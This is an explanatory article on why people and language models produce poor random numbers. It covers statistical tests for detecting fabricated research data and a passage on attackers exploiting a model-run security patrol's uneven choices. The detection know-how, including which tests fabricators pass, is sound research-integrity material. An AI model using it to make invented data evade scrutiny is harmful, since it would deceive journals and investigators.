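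Kareev's *Not That Bad After All* (1992) links short stretches to over-alternation more directly. Across all sequences of ten tosses, the average alternation rate is 50 percent. Among those with exactly five heads, it is 5/9, or 56 percent, the same fraction as in the first step of Rabin's urn. For six tosses with three heads, it is 60 percent. So a person who aims for typical, balanced stretches of six to ten tosses will switch about as often as the participants in Falk and Konold's review. Kareev estimated the length of the stretches people work with and found that it was closely related to age, as expected if the length depends on short-term memory, which grows during childhood.

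People would also need a lot of experience to correct a slightly wrong idea of randomness. Williams and Griffiths, in *Why Are People Bad At Randomness* (2013), argue that judging randomness is mathematically hard even without cognitive bias. A statistical test needs nearly 200 coin tosses to reliably detect a source that switches between heads and tails 60 percent of the time, and few people have watched that many tosses while checking how often they switched.

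Warren, Gostoli and colleagues (2017) tested Hahn and Warren's idea in *A Re-Examination of “Bias” in Human Randomness Perception*. Twelve students watched 600 random 0s and 1s in blocks of 20, then typed 600 of their own. By the usual measure the students were biased, since they typed a given run of four identical digits about 0.7 times per block on average, compared with 1.06 for a fair source.

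Warren and colleagues got a different result when they instead counted the share of blocks that contained each of the 16 four-digit patterns at least once. The students' shares had a correlation of 0.97 with those from a fair source. Even small biases noticeably lowered this correlation in simulations, so the match is not trivial. But a high correlation means only that the same patterns were relatively rare in both sets, not that they were equally rare. The match also became much worse for patterns longer than five digits.

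Warren and colleagues conclude that the behavior is well adapted to the way people experience chance and shouldn't be dismissed as a failing. That may be a fair judgment of the students, but a tester can still detect their sequences by counting every appearance of a pattern.

### Unclear instructions

Some supposed errors may be reasonable responses to the experimenter's request. Williams and Griffiths credit this concern to the psychologist Raymond Nickerson, whose 2002 review warned about ambiguous and misleading instructions. *Instruction effects on randomness in sequence generation* (Guseva, Bogler and colleagues, 2023) explains the review's distinction between a random process and a random-looking product. A fair coin can produce ten heads in a row, which don't look random. The digits of pi look random but follow from a fixed calculation. Someone told only to "make a random sequence"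 may try to make it look random, in which case it is sensible to leave out long runs.

Some instructions rule out patterns that chance would produce. One classic experiment asked for a "completely jumbled" sequence without series such as 1-2-3-4-5, so participants who followed the instructions had to depart from chance. In *Psychological conceptions of randomness*, Ayton, Hunt and Wright (1989) objected that many randomness tasks were logically problematic.

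Guseva and colleagues measured how much the wording of instructions matters. They had 388 people online choose heads or tails 1,000 times each, and gave each person one of five instructions. People told to be as irregular as possible or to mentally simulate a coin produced the most random sequences. People told to choose "randomly", to choose freely, or to guess which of two coins was darker produced less random sequences.

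Better instructions don't remove the bias entirely. Participants in Angelike and Musch's experiment imagined drawing digits from a hat, with repeats clearly allowed, but still repeated digits too rarely.

### Examples, feedback and competition

If people have learned a wrong idea of chance, watching random sequences might correct it. In a second experiment, Warren and colleagues had 72 people invent 600 coin tosses, watch 600 random ones and then invent 600 more. They summarized each invented set with a simple model in which people behave like a fair coin except after three identical tosses. The fitted chance of switching after three identical tosses was about 77 percent before watching and 62 percent afterward, compared with 50 percent for a fair coin.

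That is a large change for a short exercise that only required watching. But everyone watched the random tosses, so the experiment can't separate the effect of watching from the effect of practice. On Warren and colleagues' broader measure, the average gap from a fair source fell only from 0.25 to 0.23.

Practice alone had little effect in a much longer experiment from 1986. *Reinforced Variability in Animals and People* (Neuringer, 2004) describes the experiment, in which Neuringer's students typed 1s and 0s over many sessions. They received no feedback for the first 6,000 responses, which were easy to distinguish from random ones. Neuringer then began showing them their scores on one statistical test. Once they passed it, he added a second, and so on up to ten. The tests included the share of 0s, the number of switches between 0 and 1, and the number of digits that differed from both neighbours.

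By the end, the students passed all ten tests they had trained on and some, but not all, of the tests they hadn't. The bias is therefore not fixed, at least when people are producing 1s and 0s and get a great deal of feedback. The failures on other tests suggest that the students partly learned to pass the ten tests without becoming random in general.

Neuringer's work with pigeons suggests that varied behavior doesn't require a concept of chance. He and Suzanne Page rewarded pigeons for spreading eight pecks over two keys in a pattern that differed from each of their last 50, and the birds' pecking came close to that of a random source. When the pigeons received food just as often whatever they pecked, they varied their patterns much less and tended toward easy ones, such as eight pecks on the same key.

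Unpredictability also helps in competition. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ, so a player whose choices follow a pattern is easier to beat. Rapoport and Budescu (1992) had pairs of people play 150 rounds, and had people in another condition invent 150 tosses of a fair coin. The players' choices were closer to random than the invented tosses.

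The result fits more than one explanation. Players can see that being predictable makes them lose, they think about an opponent's moves instead of a record of past answers, and they don't have to imagine what a coin would do. Kikumoto and Mayr (2019), in *Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure*, found that students in a similar game relied on a theory of their opponent after a win but chose more randomly after a loss. They cite a study in which rats did much the same, choosing almost completely at random after a single failure. People may thus be able to stop relying on past choices for a while after that approach fails.

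### Following a rule instead

A person who needs a few random-looking digits can avoid the problem by doing arithmetic. Shallcross (1999), in *How to generate random number sequences (in your head)*, asked an online forum for a method that needs no tools, and the mathematician George Marsaglia replied with one. Start with a two-digit number as the seed. To get the next number, add the tens digit to six times the units digit. Starting from 23, that gives 2 + 18 = 20, then 2 + 0 = 2, and the sequence continues:

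23, 20, 02, 12, 13, 19, 55, 35, ...

The units digits are the output: 3, 0, 2, 2, 3, 9, 5, 5. This list already has two immediate repeats, which a person inventing digits would probably have avoided.

Yu (2011) explains why the method works. For a number with tens digit $t$ and units digit $u$,

$$6(10t + u) = 60t + 6u = 59t + (t + 6u)$$

so the next number, $t + 6u$, is what remains after multiplying the current one by 6 and subtracting a multiple of 59. Repeating this step visits every number from 1 to 58 before returning to the start. Marsaglia's post gives the period, the number of steps before the sequence repeats, as 59, but Wayne, in *An RNG that runs in your brain*, lists the whole cycle and finds 58.

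Choosing a different seed changes little. Cook (2025), in *Cycles in Marsaglia’s mental RNG*, shows that the seeds from 1 to 58 all lie on the same cycle, and that seeds from 60 to 99 enter it within two steps. The seed 59 repeats itself, since 5 + 6 × 9 = 59, and produces only 9s. Cook calls the generator terrible by software standards but better than most people.

The full cycle contains the digits 0 and 9 five times each and the other eight digits six times each. That is as even as 58 digits can be, and 58 random digits would be this even only about once in 100,000 tries. The cycle has eight immediate repeats, slightly more than the 5.8 expected by chance, so repeats aren't too rare, as they are in people's sequences. But some pairs of digits never occur. A number ending in 0 must be 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50, so the digit after a 0 is always between 1 and 5.

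Anyone who knows the rule can also predict the generator easily, because two consecutive output digits are enough to work out the number that produced them. If the digits are 3 and 0, the first number ended in 3, and six times 3 is 18. Adding the tens digit must give a number ending in 0, so the tens digit is 2 and the first number was 23. The observer can then calculate every later digit.

Wayne found that multiplying by 18 instead of 6 gives a period of 178 and allows every pair of digits. After about ten minutes of learning the 18 times table, Wayne could produce a digit roughly every five seconds.

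## Do data that people invent carry the same marks?

The volunteers in these experiments were trying to be random. Someone who makes up measurements is usually trying to reach a particular result, and considers randomness only enough to make the numbers look real. Invented data may therefore show the fabricator's habits, but those habits may differ from the ones psychologists see in the laboratory.

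### Why last digits can reveal fabrication

The best-known test looks at the last digits of the numbers. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which deals with misconduct in health research funded by the US government, explains the reasoning in *Check Rightmost Digits for Uniform Distribution*. Suppose an instrument measures the radioactivity of a sample three times and gives counts of 5179, 5118 and 5134. All three start with 51, which describes the sample. The last two digits change each time and have little biological meaning. In a large collection of such counts, each digit from 0 to 9 should come last about equally often.

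A fabricator has to get the left-hand digits right, because they determine whether the experiment seems to have worked. ORI argues that the right-hand digits get little thought, so they can reflect the digits the person prefers at the time.

This reasoning holds only if genuine values vary widely compared with the last digit. Radioactive counts near 5,000 have a standard deviation (a measure of typical scatter) of about 71, which is far more than is needed. If values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five units of the last digit, each digit comes last between 9.8 and 10.2 percent of the time. With a standard deviation of two units, the most common last digit can appear 20 percent of the time and the rarest less than 2 percent. First-year students' ages, for example, vary so little that their last digits are far from uniform, even if everyone reports them honestly.

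ORI describes two cases in which the test agreed with other evidence. In the first, a researcher's notebook contained some radioactivity counts that the counter could not have produced, because nobody had cut the radioactive spots out of the experimental sheets to measure them. The last digits of these counts differed significantly from a uniform distribution, while those of other counts in the notebook, which were supported by the counter's printed tapes, did not. The researcher accepted a three-year exclusion from federal funding.

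In the second case, the notebooks contained no supporting data for one column of a published table. That column failed the last-digit test, while the columns with supporting data passed. The journal paper was retracted, and the government recovered more than $1 million from two universities in a related settlement.

In both cases, investigators could compare the doubtful numbers with supported numbers from the same work, which is a good check on whether it was reasonable to expect uniform digits. But ORI chose these two successes as illustrations, so they don't show how often the test misses fabricated data or flags honest data.

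A fabricator who knows about the test may still fail it. Mosimann, Wiseman and Edelman (1995), in *Data fabrication*, asked volunteers to invent three-digit lottery numbers and to try to make the digits random in all three places. Many couldn't produce a uniform distribution. The volunteers did best in the leftmost place, but those who succeeded in one place were no more likely to succeed in another.

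The volunteers chose 8,280 digits. From most to least popular, the order was 1, 2, 3, 6, 4, 9, 7, 0, 8, 5. The digit 7 came seventh, although people choose it most often when they name just one digit, so the favored digits evidently depend on the task.

The digits people favor also depend on the person, since Mosimann and colleagues found no strong correlations between different people's choices. An investigator therefore can't look for a standard set of "fabricator's digits" and has to test for any imbalance, which needs more numbers than testing for particular digits.

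### First digits and later digits

A different test uses first digits, which are often far from uniform in genuine data. If a town's population grows by 5 percent a year, it takes about 14 years to go from 10,000 to 20,000, but only about two years to go from 90,000 to 100,000. As the town grows from 10,000 to 100,000, its population starts with a 1 about 30 percent of the time and with a 9 less than 5 percent of the time.

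Many collections of numbers that span several orders of magnitude follow the same pattern, known as Benford's law. The probability that the first digit is $d$ is

$$P(d) = \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

The pattern fades quickly in later digits, as these probabilities from Diekmann (2004), in *Not the First Digit! Using Benford's Law to Detect Fraudulent Scientific Data*, illustrate:

| Digit | First place | Second place | Third place | Fourth place |
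|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 12.0% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 30.1% | 11.4% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 17.6% | 10.9% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 7.9% | 9.7% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 9 | 4.6% | 8.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Auditors have used the law to look for false figures in accounts, on the assumption that people who invent numbers don't know about it. Diekmann tested whether this would work for regression coefficients, which estimate how much one quantity changes with another. Students in statistics courses at the University of Bern had to invent four-digit coefficients to support the claim that higher unemployment benefits make unemployment last longer.

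In the first two experiments, with 10 and 13 students, the second digits of the invented numbers differed significantly from Benford's law, but the first digits did not. A third experiment collected enough numbers to test each of 14 students separately, at a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The first digits differed significantly from the law for only three students, but the second digits did for 10, the third for 12 and the fourth for 13.

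Some of these students invented only 20 to 50 coefficients, too few for the chi-square test to be reliable. But all eight students who supplied at least 50 fourth digits failed the test, so small samples don't explain the result.

The first-digit test performed even worse on genuine data. Diekmann collected two samples of coefficients from the *American Journal of Sociology*. One fitted Benford's law, but the other, with 1,457 coefficients, differed significantly from it, mainly because 10.1 percent started with a 5 instead of the expected 7.9 percent. The 882 invented coefficients from the third experiment, pooled, passed the same test. The difference in sample size partly explains these results, since a larger sample reveals smaller departures, but they still suggest that the test is of little use to an investigator.

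Invented data may pass a first-digit test because people naturally prefer smaller first digits. Burns, in *Do people fit to Benford's law*, calls this a "Benford bias", a tendency to produce numbers that lean toward the law without matching it exactly. Diekmann and Jann (2010), in *Benford's Law and Fraud Detection*, concluded that it was very doubtful whether the law could separate manipulated estimates from genuine ones.

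The later digits look more promising, but Diekmann checked only the first two digits of genuine coefficients. The experiment therefore shows that invented third and fourth digits are usually uneven, but not how often genuine ones would fail the same test.

### One laboratory's counts

In *Statistical Detection of Potentially Fabricated Numerical Data* (2013), Pitt and Hill examined notebooks from a radiation biology laboratory where Hill had worked and had suspected one research specialist of fabrication. Nine colleagues had followed the same or similar procedures, which gave Pitt and Hill an unusually large set of real records for comparison. Many of the numbers came from a Coulter counter, a machine that counts cells as they pass through a narrow opening, and workers copied the counts by hand from its display.

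The digits 2, 5 and 9 each ended about 14 percent of the specialist's 5,155 Coulter counts, while 4 ended only 6.5 percent. The chi-square for these last digits was 456, whereas uniformly random digits would give a chi-square of 9 on average. The colleagues' 2,942 counts had a chi-square of 16.0, just below the usual cutoff of 16.92. Counts from two outside laboratories also passed the test.

Pitt and Hill conclude that the specialist's data were not genuine. This is their allegation, not an official finding. They acknowledge that few colleagues were doing such experiments at the same time as the specialist, so conditions may have differed, but they found no sign that the equipment or materials had changed.

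The specialist's counts also ended in a double digit, such as 44 or 77, more often than laboratory studies of random digits would predict. This happened in 12.3 percent of the counts, compared with 10 percent expected by chance and 9.9 percent among the colleagues. If the specialist invented the counts, the usual tendency to avoid repetition didn't extend to the digits within a number.

Another test was based on how someone might fake data to get a desired result. The workers grew each sample of cells in three dishes, counted the colonies in each and used the average. The easiest way to fake a set of three is to write down the average you want, then add some amount to get the second count and subtract a similar amount to get the third. The set then contains its own average, as with 93, 100 and 86, which average 93.

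Pitt and Hill calculated how often a set should contain its own rounded average if colony counts varied by chance. They expected about 220 such sets among the specialist's 1,343 and found 690. Among the colleagues' 572 sets, they expected 108 and found 109. This test requires knowing how the experiment worked and which number mattered. Here it separated the specialist from the colleagues at least as clearly as the last digits did.

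### When researchers fabricate data on request

In the most direct test of these methods, researchers fabricated complete data sets for an experiment that other laboratories had actually run (Hartgerink, 2020, *Contributions towards understanding and building sustainable science*, doctoral thesis). The experiment was the Stroop task, in which people name the color in which a word is printed. They usually take longer when the word names a different color, such as "red" printed in green.

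Hartgerink recruited 28 researchers, mostly from psychology departments in the Netherlands. Each invented results for 25 imaginary participants, giving an average response time and a standard deviation for when word and color matched and for when they didn't. The researchers could take as long as they liked. They received €100, and the three whose fabrications were hardest to detect won another €100. For comparison, Hartgerink used 21 data sets from Many Labs 3, a large public project whose contributors had little to gain from fabrication.

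The accuracy score was the AUROC, the chance that a test rates a randomly chosen fabricated set as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| What the test examined | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last digits (four tests) | 0.38 to 0.51 |
| First digits, compared with Benford's law (four tests) | 0.02 to 0.55 |
| Correlations among averages and standard deviations (four tests) | 0.55 to 0.84 |
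| Size of the Stroop effect | 0.98 |
| How much the standard deviations varied (two tests) | 1.00 |

Last digits did not help to detect fabrication here. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, no last-digit test flagged more than two of the 28 fabricated sets, and the tests flagged genuine sets about as often. First digits were misleading in three of the four tests, because the genuine data were further from Benford's law than the invented data. Response times fit the law poorly because their range is narrow. Nobody responds in under 50 milliseconds, and few people take more than two seconds.

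The successful tests measured properties that are harder to imagine. Real people differ a lot in how consistent their response times are, so their standard deviations vary widely. The fabricators made their imaginary participants too similar. They also made the Stroop effect too large, and only three of the 28 invented effects fell within the range of the genuine ones. People seem to underestimate how uneven chance can be both when they make participants too similar and when they balance heads and tails too evenly in short sequences, but in the Stroop data the mark appears in the spread of the values, not in their digits.

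The correlations between a person's average and standard deviation, which someone inventing data may not think to imitate, gave scores of 0.82 and 0.83. The correlation between standard deviations in the two conditions gave only 0.55.

These scores measure how well a test ranks data sets, but an investigator with a single suspicious data set has nothing to rank it against. When Hartgerink applied the variance test with the usual 5 percent cutoff, all 49 sets failed, including the 21 genuine ones. The test assumes that every participant has the same underlying variability, which isn't true of real people. It separated the fabricated sets from the genuine ones perfectly only because the two groups failed in different ways, and an investigator would need genuine data to learn that difference.

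Good comparison data can also be hard to find. Published effects tend to be larger than a typical repeat of the experiment would find, so Hartgerink warns that the fabricated effects would have looked more normal if compared with published studies.

An earlier study in the same thesis gave weaker results. Hartgerink asked whether 39 sets of averages and standard deviations that psychologists had invented could be told apart from 36 genuine sets. The data were for experiments on anchoring, the tendency for a number in a question to pull people's answers toward it. The size of the anchoring effect gave scores of about 0.74, and the best variance test gave 0.83. Although that test ranked the sets fairly well, with a 1 percent cutoff it flagged only nine of the 39 fabricated sets and none of the genuine ones.

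Some participants in both studies used random number generators. In the anchoring study, the 11 who did so were harder to detect by the size of their effects, with an average score of about 0.60, compared with 0.80 for the other 28. In the Stroop study, 19 of the 28 participants used a generator, but it made no consistent difference. The effect-size score was 0.99 with a generator and 0.97 without, and the variance tests were perfect for both groups.

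The groups were small, and participants chose for themselves whether to use a generator, so the comparison is weak. Still, a generator might not help much, because it draws values at random from whatever distribution the user specifies. If the user specifies an effect that is too large or invented participants who are too alike, the data will be implausible even though the last digits look random.

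### Why digit tests work in some settings and fail in others

Sample size is one explanation for the difference. Each last-digit test in the Stroop study used only 25 values, half the minimum for a reliable chi-square test. The counts from Pitt and Hill's specialist help show how much this matters. Their chi-square of 456 was 447 above the average of 9 expected from fair digits. Divided by 5,155 counts, that is a signal of about 0.087 per count. This is stronger than the 0.0625 of the imaginary source that favored 7 and 8, but a tester would still need about 180 counts for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. With 25 counts, the chance would be only about one in eight.

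The Stroop result doesn't show that the fabricators' digits were random. Their pooled last digits were close to uniform, but pooling can hide individual preferences. If one person favors 3 and another favors 8, their combined digits may look even. Mosimann and colleagues' volunteers did favor different digits.

Small samples can't be the whole explanation, because some of Diekmann's students failed on later digits with only 20 to 26 numbers. The way people made the data probably matters too. In Diekmann's third experiment, students had about 35 minutes to invent up to 100 four-digit coefficients, and most didn't finish. Hartgerink's participants had unlimited time, a financial reason to avoid detection and, in most cases, a random number generator. The nine who didn't use one were no easier to detect by their last digits, although nine people are too few to settle the question.

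Digit tests have also worked on data fabricated by computer. *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data* describes a test on genetic measurements from 100 tumor samples. The study added 50 fake samples, made by drawing random numbers, resampling real values or filling in missing values by statistical estimation. A program trained on labeled examples could use the frequencies of digits to separate real from fake with nearly perfect accuracy. This differs from detecting a person's favorite digits, because the program could learn any difference between the real samples and the known fakes. An investigator also rarely has examples of the method a fabricator used.

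Someone may also invent only part of a data set. If a quarter of the values are invented and the rest have fair last digits, each digit's departure from 10 percent is a quarter as large as in wholly invented data. The chi-square test squares these departures, so a tester needs 16 times as many counts to detect the same bias. For the specialist's bias, that raises the number from 180 to nearly 2,900.

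### Honest data with uneven digits

Uneven last digits can also have innocent causes. Doctors and nurses who read blood pressure by eye often round to the nearest 0 or 5, so their readings would clearly fail a last-digit test even though the patients and measurements were real. The rounding can still do harm, for example by moving a patient across the threshold for treatment.

Instruments and arithmetic can have similar effects. Walter and Richards demonstrated this in *Legal Defenses to the Use of Data Digits to Identify Fabricated Data* with Brady, Texas, a small town often called the center of the state. They measured 50 distances on a map from Brady to places near the state border, then invented another 50 that put Brady closer to the exact center, making up every digit after the decimal point.

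Both sets passed the test, with a last-digit chi-square of 8.0 for the real distances and 6.8 for the invented ones. This isn't surprising, because in a list of only 50 numbers the test would miss even a bias as strong as the specialist's about three times in four.

The more damaging result for the test was that real distances could fail it after ordinary rounding or unit conversion. When Walter and Richards rounded the real distances to the nearest quarter of an inch, only four last digits were possible, and the chi-square rose to 89.6. They also converted the original measurements to kilometers. With one map scale the real distances still passed, with a chi-square of 10.8, but with a slightly different scale they failed, with 21.2. The invented distances passed with both scales.

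Rounding rules can also favor certain digits. Under one common rule, a number halfway between two whole numbers rounds to the even one, so 12.5 becomes 12 and 13.5 becomes 14. If the dropped digit is uniformly distributed, about 55 percent of the rounded numbers will be even and 45 percent odd. With enough data, a chi-square test would detect this imbalance.

The same kind of arithmetic can sometimes expose fabrication. In a case described by the Office of Research Integrity, handwritten data had three decimal places but the spreadsheet had four, and the extra digit was always 0 or 5, as happens when such numbers are divided by two. This pattern helped investigators show that someone had invented the data for a third rat by averaging the data for two others. The uneven digits were evidence of a calculation, and the misconduct was presenting the results as measurements of another animal.

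Comparing suspicious data with trusted data from the same laboratory can rule out many innocent explanations, as long as the two sets are alike. A dispute over whether the sets were alike helped decide one of the best-known misconduct cases in the United States. In 1994 ORI concluded that the immunologist Thereza Imanishi-Kari had fabricated data connected with a 1986 paper in the journal *Cell*. According to Hartgerink, statisticians developed last-digit analysis during this case.

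The Departmental Appeals Board cleared Imanishi-Kari of the charges in *Thereza Imanishi-Kari, Ph.D., DAB No. 1582* (1996). The appeals panel accepted that most of ORI's calculations were accurate but rejected the assumptions behind them. The panel found that ORI hadn't shown that the experiments should produce the randomness ORI expected, and that the unquestioned data were not comparable with the suspect data. One of ORI's statistical experts testified that the statistics alone wouldn't lead him to conclude that the data were fabricated.

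### False alarms when fabrication is rare

Even a test with sound assumptions can give mostly false alarms when fabrication is rare, as in Hill's drug-test example. Hartgerink cites a survey-based estimate that about 2 percent of scientists admit to fraudulent behavior. The share of fabricated data sets could be higher, because some people won't admit to fraud, or lower, because someone who fabricated one data set may have produced many honest ones, but 2 percent is reasonable for an illustration.

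Suppose a journal tests 1,000 data sets, of which 20 are fabricated. The test catches 80 percent of fabricated sets and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest ones. It flags 16 of the 20 fabricated sets and 49 of the 980 honest ones, so only 16 of the 65 flagged sets, or about 25 percent, are fabricated.

A flagged data set is more likely to be fabricated when fabrication is common. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* examined individual patients' data from 153 clinical trials and found fabricated data in 26 percent of the trials. At that rate, 260 of the 1,000 data sets would be fabricated. The same test would flag 208 of them and 37 honest ones, so about 85 percent of the data sets it flagged would be fabricated.

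A stricter cutoff reduces false alarms due to chance. With a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, the journal in the first example would flag only about one honest data set. But it would need nearly twice as many digits in each set to keep catching 80 percent of the fabrications.

A stricter cutoff does much less to reduce false alarms from innocent digit preference. Suppose rounding or a coarse instrument makes the last digits in one of every ten honest data sets so uneven that the set always fails. The original test then flags these 98 honest sets, another 44 by chance, and the 16 fabricated ones, so only about 10 percent of its alarms are correct. The stricter cutoff removes nearly all of the 44 but none of the 98, which raises the share of correct alarms to only about 14 percent.

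In *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* (2019), an earlier version of the two fabrication studies, Hartgerink, Voelkel and colleagues therefore advise against widespread automatic screening. They recommend comparing suspicious data with genuine data on the same topic.

An editor can also ask for the original records. *Can I trust this paper?* reports that journal editor T. Miyakawa requested the raw data behind 41 articles whose results looked suspiciously good. According to the review, the authors withdrew 21 of the articles immediately. The journal rejected another 19 because the data were incomplete or didn't match the reported results.

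## Which numbers do language models favor, and do they err as people do?

Favorite digits vary from person to person, so an investigator can't look up a fabricator's. A language model's habits are easier to study because a tester can ask the same model the same question hundreds of times, in separate conversations. A person would remember the earlier answers.

### One number at a time

These independent requests produce very concentrated answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that 97 percent of picks from 1 to 10 by OpenAI's GPT-4o were 7. It also found that the model answered 42 in 78 percent of 200 requests for a random integer from 1 to 100. Only 15 of the 100 numbers appeared, while 200 fair draws would include about 87.

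The favored value depends on the request. GPT-4o answered G to 47 percent of requests for a letter and heads to 85 percent of requests for a coin toss. Its random decimals between 0 and 1 all lay between 0.27 and 0.76, although about half of uniform draws would fall outside that range.

Ruling out the favored number does little to reduce the bias. When told not to pick 42, GPT-4o never did, but it gave 37 in 52 percent of calls. When told not to pick 7, it gave 3 in 71 percent of its picks from 1 to 10.

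Five models from other families or later generations had their own favored numbers in the same test:

| Source | Most common number from 1 to 100 | Share of 200 answers | Different numbers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 42 | 78% | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 42 | 91% | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 47 | 100% | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 53 | 89% | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 1 | 33% | 18 |
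| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 73 | 11% | 59 |
| Fair draw | varies | about 3% | about 87 |

GPT-5.4's answers were by far the most varied, but they were clearly not uniform. It gave 73 in 22 of 200 calls, whereas the most common number in 200 fair draws usually appears six or seven times. On the smaller range of 1 to 5, it gave one value 46 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected from a uniform choice.

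Newer models don't always give more varied answers. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are newer than GPT-4o, but their answers were more concentrated. All of these companies have since released newer versions, and the figures in the table may not apply to those versions.

### How much one answer reveals

Suppose you receive the number 42 and know that it came either from GPT-4o or from a fair draw. The model gives 42 about 78 percent of the time and a fair draw gives it 1 percent of the time, so this answer is 78 times likelier from the model. Because separate requests are independent, the factors multiply. Two answers of 42 are

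$$\left(\frac{0.78}{0.01}\right)^2 = 78^2 \approx 6{,}000$$

times likelier from GPT-4o than from a fair source.

As in Hill's drug test, how rare GPT-4o is among the sources also matters. If only one source in 1,000 were GPT-4o and the rest were fair, a single 42 would be about 13 times as likely to have come from a fair source as from GPT-4o. After two 42s in a row, GPT-4o would be about six times as likely as a fair source.

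This calculation requires knowing which number the model favors. A tester who doesn't know can ask the same source twice and check whether the answers match. Two fair draws from 1 to 100 match 1 percent of the time. Two answers from GPT-4o match at least 60 percent of the time, because both are 42 that often. The method works poorly on GPT-5.4. If that model divided its other answers evenly among the remaining 58 numbers it gave, two of its answers would match only about 2.6 percent of the time.

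People and language models like some of the same numbers, which makes it harder to tell them apart by the numbers they pick. People in Nelson's survey also named 42 among their favorites, and it is famous as the answer to the meaning of life in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

### Earlier tests, and other languages

Researchers noticed these preferences in older models too. Hopkins, Renda and Carbin (2023) asked models for sequences of uniform random numbers and found that some values came up too often. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) studied single numbers, with 75,600 requests to six models in seven languages and at six temperatures.

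The most common answer was usually 3 for the range 1 to 5 and 7 for the range 1 to 10. For 1 to 100, popular answers included 37, 42, 47 and 73. The models avoided the ends of each range. For 1 to 100, only DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 gave any number below 20 or above 90.

Coronado-Blázquez interprets these results as models reproducing human biases. People do tend to pick 3 or 4 when choosing from 1 to 5, and 7 when choosing from 1 to 10. The resemblance is weaker for 1 to 100, where different models favor different numbers and the evidence on people's favorites is poor. Even when a model favors the same number as people, it can give that number much more often.

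A model's favored numbers also depend on the language of the request. When asked for a number from 1 to 10 at the highest temperature setting, Gemini 2.0 chose 7 in all 100 English requests but in only 57 French and 34 Japanese ones. A tester who learned a model's favored numbers in English could therefore miss the ones it favors in Japanese.

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before answering, so Coronado-Blázquez could read how it reached its numbers. The reasoning mentioned dice, coins or another physical source of randomness in about 60 percent of cases, and the digits of pi in about 10 percent. Sometimes the model reported the result of a program it could not run. It produced up to 40 candidate numbers for a single request, and its final answer often differed from the one its reasoning had settled on. The reasoning made its answers only slightly more varied than those of the best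 models that replied at once.

### Beyond uniform numbers

Realistic data usually requires numbers that follow another distribution, such as a bell curve. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 distributions, from a weighted coin to curves that occasionally produce extreme values. For each distribution, each model generated 1,000 numbers through independent requests and another 1,000 through batch generation, in which it writes all the numbers in one reply and can see those it has already given.

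A perfect random source would usually pass all 15 tests, since each has a 1 percent false-alarm rate. With independent requests, 10 of the 11 models passed none and the other passed one. In batch generation, the median model passed one and the best, GPT-4o, passed six.

A test on 1,000 numbers can detect fairly small errors, so a model can fail it even if its numbers are only slightly off. But when each number came from an independent request, the errors were large. Zhao and colleagues measured them as the average distance the numbers would have to move to match the right distribution. For decimals between 0 and 1, a fair source would score about 0.01, and a model that always answered 0.5 would score 0.25. Seven of the 11 models scored between 0.15 and 0.17, and three scored above 0.25.

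The weighted coin is a simpler example of the problem. One outcome should have come up 70 percent of the time, but seven models missed that target by about 30 percentage points, as they would if they always gave the likelier outcome. GPT-4o did that in a similar test in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. Told to give A with a probability of 70 percent and B with 30 percent, it gave A in all 200 calls. With the percentages swapped, it gave B in all 200. It evidently used the instruction only to pick the likelier answer.

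The models also produced too little variation when the numbers were part of a longer text. Zhao and colleagues asked six models to write 1,000 image descriptions each, all of a person wearing a coat, and specified how the details should vary. Heights should have followed a bell curve with an average of 169 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, but the models' standard deviations ranged from 0.9 to 5.6 cm. Coat colors should have been evenly split among seven options, but 96 percent of Llama 3.3's coats were green.

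The researchers who fabricated Stroop data for Hartgerink made a similar mistake. This may be the most useful resemblance between people and models for an investigator, because checking the spread of the values may help in both cases.

Batch generation is more accurate partly because a model can compensate for earlier answers. If 3 has come up too often, the model can choose other digits for a while. But when Zhao and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2 for batches of 50 to 2,000 numbers, the match with the target got steadily worse beyond about 1,000.

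### A preference for the middle of a list

*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested Gemini and Qwen3 models with 1,024 independent requests at a time. The models again favored 7 and 42, and all four models in the main comparison, including Gemini 3 Pro, decisively failed a chi-square test on the digits 0 to 9. With its written reasoning turned off, Qwen3 answered 42 every time it was asked for a number from 1 to 100.

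Some preferences depended on the order of the options. When the prompt listed "left, right, up, down, fire", the most common choice was "up", the third option. When it listed "up, down, left, right, fire", the most common choices were "left" and "right", the third and fourth options. Position therefore seems to have mattered more than the words.

The same habit appears when models write multiple-choice questions. The Gemini models that Gu and colleagues tested tended to make C the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues asked six models for 1,000 medical questions each, with the correct answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D, and all six failed. GPT-OSS-120B put 55 percent of its correct answers at C and less than 5 percent at A. GPT-4o put 47 percent at B, so a student could get nearly half of its questions right by always choosing B.

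An attacker could exploit this preference too. Gu and colleagues told models to act as a security patrol that inspects one of four servers, A to D, and to choose each with equal probability. If the patrol chooses evenly, an attack on any server succeeds 75 percent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected C in 70 percent of calls and B in nearly 30 percent, which left A and D almost unguarded. An attacker who watched long enough would choose D and succeed 99.9 percent of the time. The figure was the same for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 96.6 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

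### Invented coin tosses

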